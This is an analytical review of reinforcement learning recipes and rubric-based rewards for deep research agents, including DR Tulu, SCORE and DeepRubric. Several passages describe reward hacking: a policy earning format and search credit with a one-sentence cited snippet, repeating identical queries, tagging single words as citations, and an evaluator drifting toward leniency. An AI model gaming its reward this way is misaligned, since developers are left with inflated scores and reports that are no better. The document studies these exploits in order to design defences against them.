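In a controlled comparison, the team trained four agents for 600 steps from the same starting point. One used DR Tulu's method, which evolves criteria for the answer only. Adding either stage scores or reflections to this method improved the average, and adding both worked best. None of the four used a fixed rubric, so the comparison supports the two additions but doesn't test whether the criteria need to change.

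The comparison with DR Tulu itself is less clear. Li and colleagues report an average of 55.5 for RubricEM after 1,400 steps and 53.6 for DR Tulu after 1,900. But DR Tulu's training continued to step 4,000, and its final scores are higher:

| Benchmark | RubricEM, step 1,400 | DR Tulu, step 1,900 | DR Tulu, step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.3 | 50.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 74.5 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
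| DeepResearch Bench | 47.8 | 43.4 | 45.4 |
| ResearchRubrics | 50.3 | 46.4 | no result |

On the first three benchmarks, the finished DR Tulu averages 58.0 and RubricEM 57.2. Before reinforcement learning, RubricEM was already 3.2 points ahead on the four-benchmark average, more than its final lead of 1.9 points over the step-1,900 model. It also used a different teacher for supervised training and different search tools. RubricEM may learn faster per step, but these figures can't establish that. The tests also leave out ScholarQA-CS2, which measures citation precision and recall.

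### Training the writer and the evaluator together

DR Tulu and RubricEM change the criteria but keep the models that write and apply them fixed. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) also train the evaluator. Their method, SCORE, uses one model as both report writer and evaluator, because they found that models that write better reports also tend to evaluate them better.

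For each question, the evaluator chooses and weights several dimensions, such as the coverage of evidence or the handling of contradictions. The writer sees this rubric before it searches and produces eight reports. The evaluator can then look for further evidence before it scores them. The reward for a report r is

$$R(r) = a(r)\left(1 + \sum_j w_j s_j(r)\right)$$

where s_j is the score on dimension j, w_j is its weight, and a(r) measures whether the report is valid or accurate. A report with an a of 0 gets no reward, however well it scores on the dimensions.

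The evaluator needs its own reward, and there is no correct rubric to compare its choices with, so SCORE rewards it for agreement between the eight reports. The program extracts each report's conclusion, compares every pair and averages the agreement. Suppose three of four reports on the CSR question recommend choosing an audience first and the fourth recommends starting with legal disclosure. Three of the six pairs agree, so the evaluator's reward is 0.5. Training makes that choice of rubric more likely if 0.5 is above the recent average and less likely if it is below.

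Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it measures stability and not correctness. If all the reports repeat the same error, the evaluator gets full reward. It also loses reward for a rubric that allows two defensible answers to the same question.

DR Tulu, by contrast, keeps the criteria on which reports score differently. The two aims can be compatible, because reports may reach the same conclusion with evidence of very different quality. But the SCORE evaluator's own reward does not favour rubrics that separate good evidence from bad.

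The team trained two small models and tested each in two agent frameworks on DeepResearch Bench. One baseline was DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

| Model and framework | Overall: before / DPO / SCORE | Valid citations (%): before / DPO / SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-deep-research | 27.0 / 26.1 / 30.1 | 22.6 / 28.0 / 30.6 |
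| Qwen2.5-7B, open-deep-research | 31.9 / 33.9 / 34.4 | 11.8 / 13.8 / 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-researcher | 28.9 / 33.6 / 33.9 | 38.2 / 34.5 / 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gpt-researcher | 32.0 / 35.9 / 35.9 | 36.1 / 30.8 / 66.2 |

SCORE improved the overall result in all four cases, but in three of them it beat DPO by about half a point or less. The gains in valid citations were larger and more consistent. Readability fell by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all four cases, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to denser, more analytical writing.

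### What keeps the evaluator strict

An evaluator that learns alongside the policy could become lenient, and rewards would rise without the reports improving. Under GRPO, leniency does harm only when it hides or distorts the differences between scores. If four reports deserve 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the evaluator adds 0.3 to each, with a maximum of 1, the scores become 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. The policy can no longer learn which of the top three is best. An evaluator that stops penalizing one fault, such as copying, does more damage because it raises the scores of reports with that fault relative to the others.

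SCORE removes the most obvious incentive for leniency, since the evaluator gets no reward for giving high scores. Several other parts of the design restrict it:

- GPT-5.2, which isn't trained, sets the dimensions that the evaluator can choose from and adjusts the evaluation environment every five steps.
- A separate check discards invalid rewards before the writer learns from them.
- A penalty discourages the shared model from moving too far from a fixed reference copy.

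None of these directly rewards the evaluator for judging correctly. The writer and evaluator also share parameters, so training the model to write in a certain style could make it rate that style more highly. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy limits such a change, but it equally limits changes that improve the evaluator's judgment.

Two of the team's experiments suggest that the balance is delicate. When they stopped training the writer but kept training the evaluator, citation validity fell sharply. They think the evaluator learned to choose superficial rubrics that made the reports agree, and that careful citation made the reports vary too much. In the other experiment, they changed the number of reports per question. The model improved little with three reports and collapsed with ten, perhaps because both roles changed too quickly.

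The benchmark results are some evidence that the evaluator did not become too lenient to be useful in the successful runs. But GPT-5.2 both guided the evaluator and did the final scoring, so the scores may have improved partly because the reports came to match what GPT-5.2 rates highly.

DR Tulu and RubricEM avoid this risk by using judges that do not learn. Their standards can still drop, because a rubric writer that compares the policy's reports only with one another may not detect when all of them get worse. The persistent criteria provide a standard that doesn't depend on the current reports. RubricEM also doesn't let its judge use the agent's own checklist as the standard, because an agent could then get full marks by writing an easy checklist.

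A developer could test for leniency directly by setting aside some reports before training, along with copies that contain planted errors, as in DeepRubric's corruption test. The evaluator would score both sets every few hundred steps. If the score gap between the originals and the faulty copies shrank, the evaluator would be getting worse at telling them apart, even if the training reward was still rising.

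## Combining the rewards in open training recipes

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, so a developer who scores content, citations, format and searching separately has to combine the scores. DeepRubric, which Zhu and colleagues trained with fixed rubrics, uses a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two reports on the CSR question both have full format and search credit, which gives each of them 0.30:

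| Report | Rubric | Citation | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller content | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Better citations | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.30 | 0.78 |

The report with better citations wins. Under these weights, 0.1 on the rubric is worth 0.25 on citations, and the winning report scores 0.1 lower on the rubric but 0.4 higher on citations. DeepRubric's rubrics average seven criteria, so if all seven have equal weight, a report can miss one entirely and make up for it by raising its citation score by 0.36.

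That may be a good trade if the missing point is minor, but not if it answers half the question. Zhu and colleagues give the rubric the largest weight because it carries the main signal about content. They used the same weights in all their rubric comparisons, so there is no evidence that these values work better than others.

A term's influence on training also depends on how much its scores vary within a group, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards in the group. Suppose the rubric scores of eight reports have a standard deviation of 0.05 and their citation scores have one of 0.20. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, these spreads become 0.025 and 0.040, so the citation scores affect the ranking more than the rubric scores do, despite their smaller weight. A developer could standardize each term within the group before adding the terms together, but this would magnify the noise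 in any term on which the reports hardly differ.

### Format and search credit

A program can pass a report to the judge only if it can find the report in the policy's output. Both DR Tulu and DeepRubric therefore give credit for using the right tags, in these proportions:

| What the program looks for | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|
| A final answer in answer tags | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one citation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
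| At least one valid search or other tool call | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reasoning in its own tags | no credit | 0.2 |

These checks need no judge, and a policy quickly learns to pass them. Shao and colleagues report that DR Tulu's format reward reached 1.0 early in training and contributed little afterward. Once every report in a group gets full credit, GRPO cancels the term, but a policy that started omitting its tags would still lose reward.

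The checks only test whether each part is present, so a policy could exploit the weighted sum. Suppose it makes six searches, copies one sentence from a snippet, cites it correctly and submits that as its report. It gets full format and search credit, a citation score of about 0.9, and zero on the rubric, for a total of 0.48. A complete but weak report with 0.2 on the rubric and 0.3 on citations gets only 0.46. Neither team reports such behaviour. A good cold start makes this exploit less likely, because the policy then begins with reports that score well above 0.48.

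Multiplying the terms would close this gap, since a rubric score of zero would make the whole reward zero. CaRR's reward is likewise zero when the answer is wrong. But a product also gives no credit for good citations in a report that scores zero on its rubric, so a weak initial policy would get little guidance.

The search reward encourages the policy to gather information before it writes. DR Tulu's search credit is the number of valid queries divided by three, capped at 1. DeepRubric divides by six and also counts calls that open a page. Neither formula depends on what the calls return, so a DR Tulu policy that sends the same query three times gets full credit.

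In DeepRubric, each tool call up to the sixth adds 0.017 to the reward, even if the search is pointless. Raising the mark on one of seven equal criteria by one grade, on the judge's five-step scale, adds only slightly more, 0.018. DeepRubric allows up to 20 rounds of tool calls during training. If the bonus were not capped at six calls, 20 calls would add 0.33, as much as raising the rubric score by 0.67.

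Runaway tool use can occur even when tool calls earn no reward. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025), drawing partly on earlier work, describes how this can happen to agents trained on short questions and rewarded only for a correct final answer. The agent first learns the format and basic tool use. As training continues, its tool calls increase sharply while its reward and its results on validation questions get worse, until it makes the same call over and over. Singh and colleagues call this reward hacking because the reward gives no incentive to search efficiently. But the agent's reward was falling, so a breakdown in training fits the facts better than a successful exploit. It also doesn't always happen. In the CaRR experiments, agents rewarded only for correct answers made fewer and fewer tool calls.

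A cap on search credit removes an incentive to keep searching, but it can't stop this kind of collapse. The two report-writing agents also have a hard limit on tool calls, which is 20 rounds for DeepRubric and 10 calls for DR Tulu (although the limit is 5 in another passage of DR Tulu's paper). Singh and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to label each search as new or redundant, and the reward for a correct answer depends on these labels. A search is redundant if it closely resembles an earlier one and returns overlapping results. This would catch the three identical queries, but it requires another judge.

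DR Tulu's policy settled at three to four calls per question, close to the point where further calls earn no more search credit. The cap may have acted as a target, but the example runs from the cold start also averaged between three and four calls on most of the long questions, so the policy may simply have kept that pattern. When Shao and colleagues varied the number of calls allowed at test time, results usually stopped improving at around five, so making three or four probably lowered scores only a little on these benchmarks.

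### Two recipes from the same starting model

DR Tulu-8B and DeepRubric-8B both start from Qwen3-8B and make eight attempts at each question, which makes them easier to compare than most agents.

| | DR Tulu-8B | DeepRubric-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 5,000 from real users and 4,000 from an existing dataset | 8,864 that a model wrote from trees of documents |
| Cold start | 16,000 example runs | 200 example runs |
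| Rubric | Search-based, with evolving criteria | Tree-based and fixed |
| Other rewards | Citation, format, search | Citation, format, search |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Search in training | Live web and paper search | Local copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers |
| Length of training | 4,000 steps | 140 steps |
| Cost of reinforcement learning | About 27,000 GPU-hours | About 750 GPU-hours |

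**DR Tulu.** Shao and colleagues took their user questions from OpenScholar and SearchArena, a collection of conversations with search-equipped models. A language model rated each question from 1 to 5 for how much searching and planning it required. "Hello" would get a 1, while a request to compare the number of remote jobs for four programming languages across the EU, excluding the UK, would get a 5. Filtering by this rating kept about 20% of the OpenScholar questions and 10% of the SearchArena questions.

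For the cold start, GPT-5 answered most of the questions with the same kinds of tools the policy would use. The team discarded runs with formatting errors and, for short questions, those with wrong answers. The finished set had about 10,000 long answers and 6,000 short ones. Training on them took 136 GPU-hours.

The cold start affects how well the model performs after reinforcement learning as well as before it. Reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B improved the model dramatically, but it still finished behind a run whose cold start used just 5% of the examples. More training before reinforcement learning didn't always help, though. In one experiment, the team had the trained model produce new runs, kept those with good rubric and citation scores, and trained on these too. The model was slightly better at the start of reinforcement learning, but its results on HealthBench and ScholarQA-CS2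 were worse afterward.

Reinforcement learning then ran for 70 days. More GPUs would not have sped it up because the search services limited how many requests the team could send. The account with the Google search provider also ran out of credit several times, and every search failed until someone refilled it. During these outages, rewards dropped and the policy made more calls as it retried. Even so, the model was better after 1,900 steps than after 1,000, which came just before one of the outages.

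Shao and colleagues released the model, training data, rubrics and code, including the library that connects the agent to its tools and the evaluation software. Another team with enough compute can therefore change one reward term and rerun the rest.

**DeepRubric.** Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write example runs for 200 of their generated questions. They trained on these for about three GPU-hours, then used reinforcement learning for roughly one pass through the remaining questions. The agent searched only local copies during training, so the team avoided search fees and outages. For the benchmarks, they replaced the local tools with live ones. They link to their code and mark the weights and training data as open too.

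DeepRubric's citation reward adds several checks to DR Tulu's. It lowers the score if cited passages have fewer than four words or 18 characters, which stops a policy from tagging single words that any source would support. It also gives credit for citing at least six different sources and for spreading the citations evenly through the text. Even spacing accounts for at most 0.008 of the total reward, so it matters only between reports that otherwise score almost the same. Even spacing has no obvious benefit for readers, since a report may need most of its sources in one section.

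The small cold start did surprisingly well. These are average scores on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench:

| Stage | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.8 | 68.3 |

DeepRubric's 200 examples produced as good a starting point as DR Tulu's 16,000. This is consistent with DR Tulu's own experiments, where 5% of its examples already brought large gains on reports. The full set mainly helped with short questions, which this average excludes. DeepRubric's examples also came from a newer model.

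In both recipes, imitation accounts for about two-thirds or more of the total improvement. Some of that could have come from reinforcement learning instead, as the run without a cold start shows. But the rewards in these recipes mostly refine a model that can already search, cite and write a report.

### What the averages hide

An average over benchmarks allows the same kind of trade as a weighted reward. Over its four benchmarks, DR Tulu averages 65.6 and OpenAI Deep Research 64.9, which Shao and colleagues describe as matching or exceeding the commercial product. The separate scores are less even:

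| Benchmark | DR Tulu-8B | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| HealthBench | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| ResearchQA | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 45.4 | 46.9 |

OpenAI's product leads on three of the four benchmarks. DR Tulu's lead on the average comes entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, where half the score measures citations and the judge reads snippets for one system and whole pages for the other. Still, coming this close with an 8-billion-parameter model is impressive, particularly given the price. Shao and colleagues estimate that a ScholarQA-CS2 question costs $0.0019 with DR Tulu and $1.80 with OpenAI's product, though the first figure is mostly the cost of running the model and the second is what a customer pays.

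*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) breaks down another agent's results on ResearchRubrics, the benchmark with handwritten criteria:

| Dimension | Step-DeepResearch | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | 72.0 | Among the agent's main strengths |
| Instruction-following | 64.9 | Kimi-Researcher scored 66.7 |
| Communication | 58.2 | Highest of the systems tested |
| Citation quality | 57.0 | Tied for highest with Gemini |
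| Implicit requirements | 54.5 | OpenAI's product scored 52.4 |

The agent scores 17.5 points higher on requirements stated in the question than on unstated ones, and Sharma and colleagues found the same weakness in other agents. A reward based only on the question's wording would do little to narrow this gap. The technical report also claims that the citation result ensures all the agent's insights are "fully substantiated by verifiable sources", but a score of 57.0 doesn't support that claim, even if it is the best in the comparison.

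Terms can also overlap. If a judge gives the top mark for depth only to reports that also cover a lot, weighting the coverage and depth scores equally gives coverage more than half of the influence. A developer can look for overlap before training by scoring a few hundred reports and checking how strongly the terms correlate.

### Comparing the costs

Zhu and colleagues report that DeepRubric needs about 13 times fewer GPU-hours than DR Tulu. They compare DeepRubric with DR Tulu's model after 1,900 steps, less than halfway through the full run. The table also includes DR Tulu's final model and DeepRubric's longer runs.

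| Run | Steps | Rollouts | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 1,000 | 256,000 | 6,000 | 66.5 |
| DR Tulu | 1,900 | 486,400 | 9,700 | 68.2 |
| DR Tulu, final | 4,000 | 1,024,000 | 27,000 | 69.8 |
| DeepRubric | 75 | 38,400 | 402 | 67.1 |
| DeepRubric | 140 | 71,680 | 750 | 68.3 |
| DeepRubric, same questions again | 285 | 145,920 | about 1,500* | 68.1 |
| DeepRubric, 18,000 questions | 280 | 143,360 | about 1,500* | 69.4 |

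*Estimated from the cost per step of the 140-step run.

The claim is accurate for DR Tulu's 1,900-step model. DeepRubric reached nearly the same average in 750 GPU-hours, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu. DeepRubric's run with 18,000 questions is the closest match to DR Tulu's final model, coming within 0.4 points of it with roughly one-eighteenth of the GPU-hours. Choosing the earlier checkpoint therefore did not exaggerate the reduction in GPU-hours.

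DeepRubric saved GPU time because it needed 6.8 times fewer rollouts than DR Tulu to reach about 68, and each rollout took about half as much GPU time (38 seconds against 72). DeepRubric's local search explains at least some of the difference per rollout, because DR Tulu had to wait for live search services. DR Tulu also ran on H100s, which are faster than DeepRubric's A100s, so the gap in computation would be wider on equal hardware, except for the time DR Tulu's GPUs spent waiting.

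Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller number of rollouts to how they construct questions and rubrics, but their own comparison suggests that the rubrics explain only part of it. The model averaged 60.8 after the cold start. After 75 steps on the same questions, it averaged 64.8 with closed-book rubrics and 67.1 with tree-based rubrics. Training with closed-book rubrics therefore achieved about 4.0 points of the 6.3-point gain. Much of the speed may come from the rest of the set-up, including the questions, larger batches and a learning rate twice as high as DR Tulu's.

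Differences of a few tenths of a point in the averages mean little. Zhu and colleagues report using 200 ResearchQA questions and the 50 English DeepResearch Bench questions, while Shao and colleagues report using 776 and 100. Yet both papers give identical scores for DR Tulu after its cold start, so Zhu and colleagues probably took some of DR Tulu's results from the earlier paper instead of measuring them on their own questions. Scores also vary when the same model is tested again. When Shao and colleagues retested the final DR Tulu with the same browsing tool, it averaged 69.4 instead of 69.8, and 69.4 is also the average of DeepRubric's best run.

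DeepRubric stopped improving on its second pass through its questions, but doubling the number of questions brought another 1.3 points over the same period. DR Tulu went through its questions 14.5 times and kept improving. Its evolving criteria could explain this, since the model can learn something new from a repeated question if the criteria have changed. DR Tulu's lower learning rate and its penalty for moving away from a reference model, which DeepRubric left out, could also explain it. Running several passes over DeepRubric's 9,000 questions with evolving criteria would help show whether the criteria make the difference.

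Zhu and colleagues estimate that their 140-step DeepRubric run cost about $1,700 and that DR Tulu's 1,900-step run cost $30,000 or more. The DeepRubric total includes $180 for generating data. The rest works out to about $2 per GPU-hour, with no separate amount for running the judge. Judging is a substantial part of the work, because every report needs a decision on each criterion and each claim. A team that paid a commercial provider for those decisions would need a larger budget.

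### Qwen3-8B as judge and rubric writer

A recipe that requires a commercial judge is expensive, and some of its gains may come from the judge's superior knowledge. The run in which Qwen3-8B replaced both GPT models tests how much DR Tulu depends on such a judge. These are the results on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GPT judges, 1,000 steps | Qwen3-8B judge, 1,000 steps |
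|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 69.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| Average | 54.5 | 59.6 | 58.3 |

Shao and colleagues give the starting average as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5. This reduces the gain from 5.7 to 5.1 points with the GPT judges and from 4.4 to 3.9 with Qwen3-8B. Training with the smaller judge still gives about three-quarters of the gain from the GPT judges, and the team concludes that the method does not rely on a stronger model.

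Nearly all of that improvement is on ScholarQA-CS2, however. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 2.3 points with the GPT judges and only 0.8 with Qwen3-8B, and on DeepResearch Bench there was almost no gain with the small judge. ScholarQA-CS2 is also the benchmark that rewards citations. One explanation is that a small model can tell whether a short snippet supports a claim but is much worse at judging a report's content, because that requires knowledge of its own.

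Some of the gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 could come from the evidence each had. Qwen3-8B can't process as much text, so it wrote new criteria from the finished reports alone, while GPT-4.1 also had the search results. The experiment also ran for 1,000 steps, a quarter of the full run, so a weak judge might catch up later, or fall further behind if the policy learned to exploit its mistakes.

The run also depended on stronger models for its initial criteria and its cold start, for which GPT-5 wrote most of the examples. DeepRubric likewise trained against an open judge but used GPT-5.1 for its example runs and for revising its rubrics. Both results suggest that a team can use an open model for the most repetitive part of the work, scoring hundreds of thousands of reports, but neither shows that a recipe can work entirely without a stronger model.

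### Which defences the teams tested

Most of the defences against reward hacking were used together in training, so their separate effects are unknown. Shao and colleagues say that testing every combination of the auxiliary rewards would have exceeded their computing budget. Zhu and colleagues varied only the rubrics. The evidence is therefore strongest on how to write rubric criteria, while the case for the format and search rewards is mainly that they seem plausible.

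| Exploit | DR Tulu's defence | DeepRubric's defence | Tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or invented content | Search-based criteria | Tree-based criteria, with documents for the judge | Yes for the source of the criteria, with mixed results for search-based ones; no for the documents |
| Copying from sources | Evolving criteria with negative weights | None specific | Not for copying; evolving criteria as a whole added up to 2 points |
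| Irrelevant Python code | Evolving criteria with negative weights | None specific | Yes, but on one question and against a weak rubric |
| Invented identifiers | Share of identifiers that resolve | Same | No; DR Tulu switched off the whole citation reward, and only after step 650 |
| Unsupported claims | Support score for each claim | Same | No, for the same reason |
| Citation tags on single words | None specific | Minimum length for cited text | No |
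| Piling up searches | Credit stops at 3 queries, plus a limit on calls | Credit stops at 6 calls, plus a limit on rounds | No |
| Repeating the same search | None specific | None specific | No defence to test |
| Leaving out required tags | Format credit | Format credit | No |

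## Whether a higher reward means a better report

Training helps readers only if a policy that earns more reward also does better on benchmarks it did not train on, and reports with higher benchmark scores are more useful. Either condition can fail while the reward keeps rising.

### From reward to benchmark

Shao and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning runs, one starting from the model that had been through DR Tulu's cold start and the other directly from Qwen3-8B. The run without a cold start earned a higher training reward but scored much lower on benchmarks. It also called its tools far more often.

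The team suggests three possible causes:

- **Different rubrics.** Experts wrote HealthBench's criteria, for example, and these may test things that the training rubrics rarely cover.
- **Different judges.** GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports in training, while most of the benchmarks use other models and prompts. The policy may have learned habits that only GPT-4.1-mini likes.
- **A weak starting model.** If all eight reports on a question are poor, the judge may prefer one for superficial reasons. GRPO then reinforces that preference at full strength.

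Shao and colleagues did not test these causes separately, but DR Tulu's final scores give little support to the second cause. ResearchQA also uses GPT-4.1-mini as its judge, so a policy that had mainly learned to please that model should have improved more there than on benchmarks with other judges. Reinforcement learning closed 23% of the gap between DR Tulu's starting score and 100 on ResearchQA, compared with 24% on HealthBench, which is judged by GPT-4.1, and 58% on ScholarQA-CS2, which is judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, and these scores don't cover the run without a cold start.

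Within a single run, a higher reward usually went with better benchmark results. A developer can therefore use the reward to track a run's progress, but not to choose between two starting models. Even then, a rise in reward isn't always reliable evidence of better reports. DR Tulu's reward jumped sharply around step 2,000, after the team had restarted the run, and the jump may have had little to do with the quality of the reports.

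The benchmarks also responded at very different speeds:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 1,000 | Step 4,000 | Share of the gain reached by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 84% |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 | 28% |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 24% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 | 17% |

A team that stopped after 1,000 steps would have concluded that the reward did almost nothing for DeepResearch Bench.

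Small gains are hard to interpret because an agent's scores vary between attempts. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 research the same questions twice, its scores differed by 17.1 points on HealthBench and 9.8 on ResearchQA (apparently the average difference per question). Judging the same answers twice changed the overall averages by no more than 0.3 points, so most of the variation came from the searching and writing. These differences largely cancel out over HealthBench's 900 test questions. On a benchmark with 100 questions and the same variation, an agent's average score would typically differ by about two points between two runs.

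### Rubrics on both sides

In both the training reward and the four benchmarks, a language model checks a report against a list of criteria. An agent could therefore score higher on both by learning to write text that satisfies checklists, without getting better at research.

WebThinker shows how much the form of an answer can affect its score. This 32-billion-parameter agent gives short answers by default, but it also has a report mode with a fixed writing workflow. Switching one version to report mode, with no further training, raised its average on the four benchmarks from 28.9 to 50.2. On ScholarQA-CS2, its rubric score rose from 36.7 to 91.2 and its answers became 48 times as long. It made only slightly more tool calls (8.2 instead of 6.9), so most of the improvement probably came from writing a report instead of a short answer.

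DR Tulu's gains from reinforcement learning are harder to explain this way, because the model already wrote reports after its cold start. Its answers are not especially long either. On ScholarQA-CS2 they are less than a third as long as those of OpenAI's product, yet they score slightly higher on the rubric (92.4 against 91.5).

Tasks of a different form provide another check. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long answers, but Shao and colleagues also tested the agent on short questions, where an answer is simply right or wrong:

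| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (single facts) | 75.5 | 75.9 | 0.4 |
| 2Wiki (facts from several articles) | 66.5 | 68.9 | 2.4 |
| WebWalkerQA (navigating websites) | 31.9 | 39.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.3 | 3.3 |

Headings and broad coverage can't make a wrong answer right, so this gain is evidence that the agent didn't only learn to satisfy checklists. Shao and colleagues call it strong generalization, but nearly three-quarters of the average gain comes from WebWalkerQA. The change on SimpleQA is negligible, and the change on 2Wiki, measured on 1,000 questions, could be noise. The results suggest that the agent became better at finding information on websites, but it could still write padded or one-sided reports.

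### Benchmark standings in 2026

Google's deep research agent came first in the original 2025 comparison on DeepResearch Bench, with a score of 48.9. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed these scores on its page *Report Synthesis on DeepResearch Bench (DRB)* in May 2026. The last column converts each score into a share of the marks that the reference reports received.

| System | Score | Share of the reference's marks |
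|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.6 | 102% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.6 | 98% |
| Quest-35B | 48.2 | 93% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 89% |
| DR Tulu | 43.4 | 77% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40.5 | 68% |

The list mixes new and old results. DR Tulu's 43.4 matches its score after 1,900 training steps, while the finished model scored 45.4. Scores also depend on the set-up. Shao and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro with search at 46.3, more than three points below its score on this list, and GPT-5 with search at 50.7, just above the list's top score.

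No single list is complete. In April, Wizwand's *deep research* page had a higher top score, 53.1 for a system called DualGraph. The LongCat team's 55.25 came from a different judge, so it doesn't belong in the same ranking.

Other benchmarks give a very different impression of how good these agents are. On DRACO, which also uses rubrics, Claude Mythos 5 led Steel.dev's leaderboard in June 2026 with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test itself, with a budget of about a million tokens and its own model Opus 4.6 as the judge. The best score on Li and colleagues' DeepResearch Bench II is only 56.1%. The two percentages are based on different criteria, so a reader can't use either one to judge what share of a report to trust.

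### Can a judge pick the better report?

Training and benchmarks both depend on a judge that can recognize the better report. *DeepResearch RewardBench* tests this ability with 331 comparisons: 160 pairs of reports, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. The questions come from DeepResearch Bench and from ResearcherBench, a set of questions about AI research with rubrics designed by experts. The judge must choose the best report without seeing the rubric behind the correct ranking. In groups of three or four, it must also rank all the reports.

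The comparison includes conventional reward models, which give each report a number without writing out any reasoning. These are the percentages of correct choices for three language models and the best conventional reward model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Best of four | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
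| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 reward model | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | |

GPT-4.1 was the most accurate judge on pairs but much weaker on larger groups, where it had to read three or four long reports at once. The reward model scored each report separately and did better on both larger group sizes. If GPT-4.1 kept its accuracy on pairs and its errors were independent, it would prefer the best of four reports to each of the other three about 78% of the time. This favours methods like ArenaRL, which show the judge two reports at a time. However, there were only 33 groups of four, so 57.6% means 19 correct choices.

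The published average includes the ordering task and counts the pairs twice, which overstates GPT-4.1's performance. Counting them once lowers GPT-4.1's average to 64.7 and the reward model's to 62.9, so the two are nearly level, while Gemini still leads.

Judges did far worse when they scored each report on its own. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's scores ranked 52.5% of pairs correctly, and DeepSeek-V3's ranked 50.6% correctly. Their scores clustered at a few values, most often 80 and 85, which produced many ties. Detailed rubrics should help, but the benchmark doesn't test judges that use model-written rubrics, as most of the open recipes do.

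The benchmark's correct answers also began as judge scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports using the original benchmarks' rubrics, and a program kept the groups with consistent scores. Three annotators, who all had PhDs or were studying for one, then ranked the reports in each group. They agreed in 63% of cases at first and in about 85% after discussion. The team dropped cases where the annotators reached no consensus or completely disagreed with the judge.

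That filtering makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the cases in which judges are most clearly wrong, so the accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be on unfiltered reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have an advantage because a model from its own family supplied many of the initial scores. *DeepResearch RewardBench* responds to the concern about circularity by noting that neither of the two main labelling judges is among the models it tests, and that conventional reward models, which are unrelated to those judges, rank consistently across its subsets. Neither point rules out a preference shared by the two Gemini models.

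The other limit is that the benchmark can't measure whether a judge resists padding, which a policy might learn to exploit. To make the test fairer, the team kept only reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, not counting web addresses, so that a judge couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one.

The filter seems to have failed to remove one published example. The lower-ranked report was 27 kilobytes long, and the better one was 6.2 kilobytes. DeepSeek-V3 chose the long report for its diagrams, code, headings and performance figures. Those performance figures came from a single blog, while the short report cited the official specification.

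### When the rubric and the reader may disagree

The same team examined 52 wrong judgments by hand and found that in 63.5% of them, the judge had applied standards that were not in the rubric. A reader might not consider those judgments wrong.

In one of these cases, the question is how reinforcement learning for small language models compares with distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. Six of the rubric's 18 points are for explaining why distillation works better.

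| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 10 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Main strength | Explains the advantages of distillation | Gives test results for reinforcement learning on small models |
| References | 21, mostly repeating one paper and one blog | 32 different ones, some from 2025 |
| Choice of the three judges | None | All three |

The benchmark counts all three judges as wrong. But someone deciding whether to train a small model with reinforcement learning might well prefer Report B, which includes a maths benchmark where the score rose from 63% to 80% for $42. The human annotators' judgments don't settle which report is better, because they were told to compare reports strictly by the rubric. A policy rewarded with this rubric would learn to write reports like Report A.

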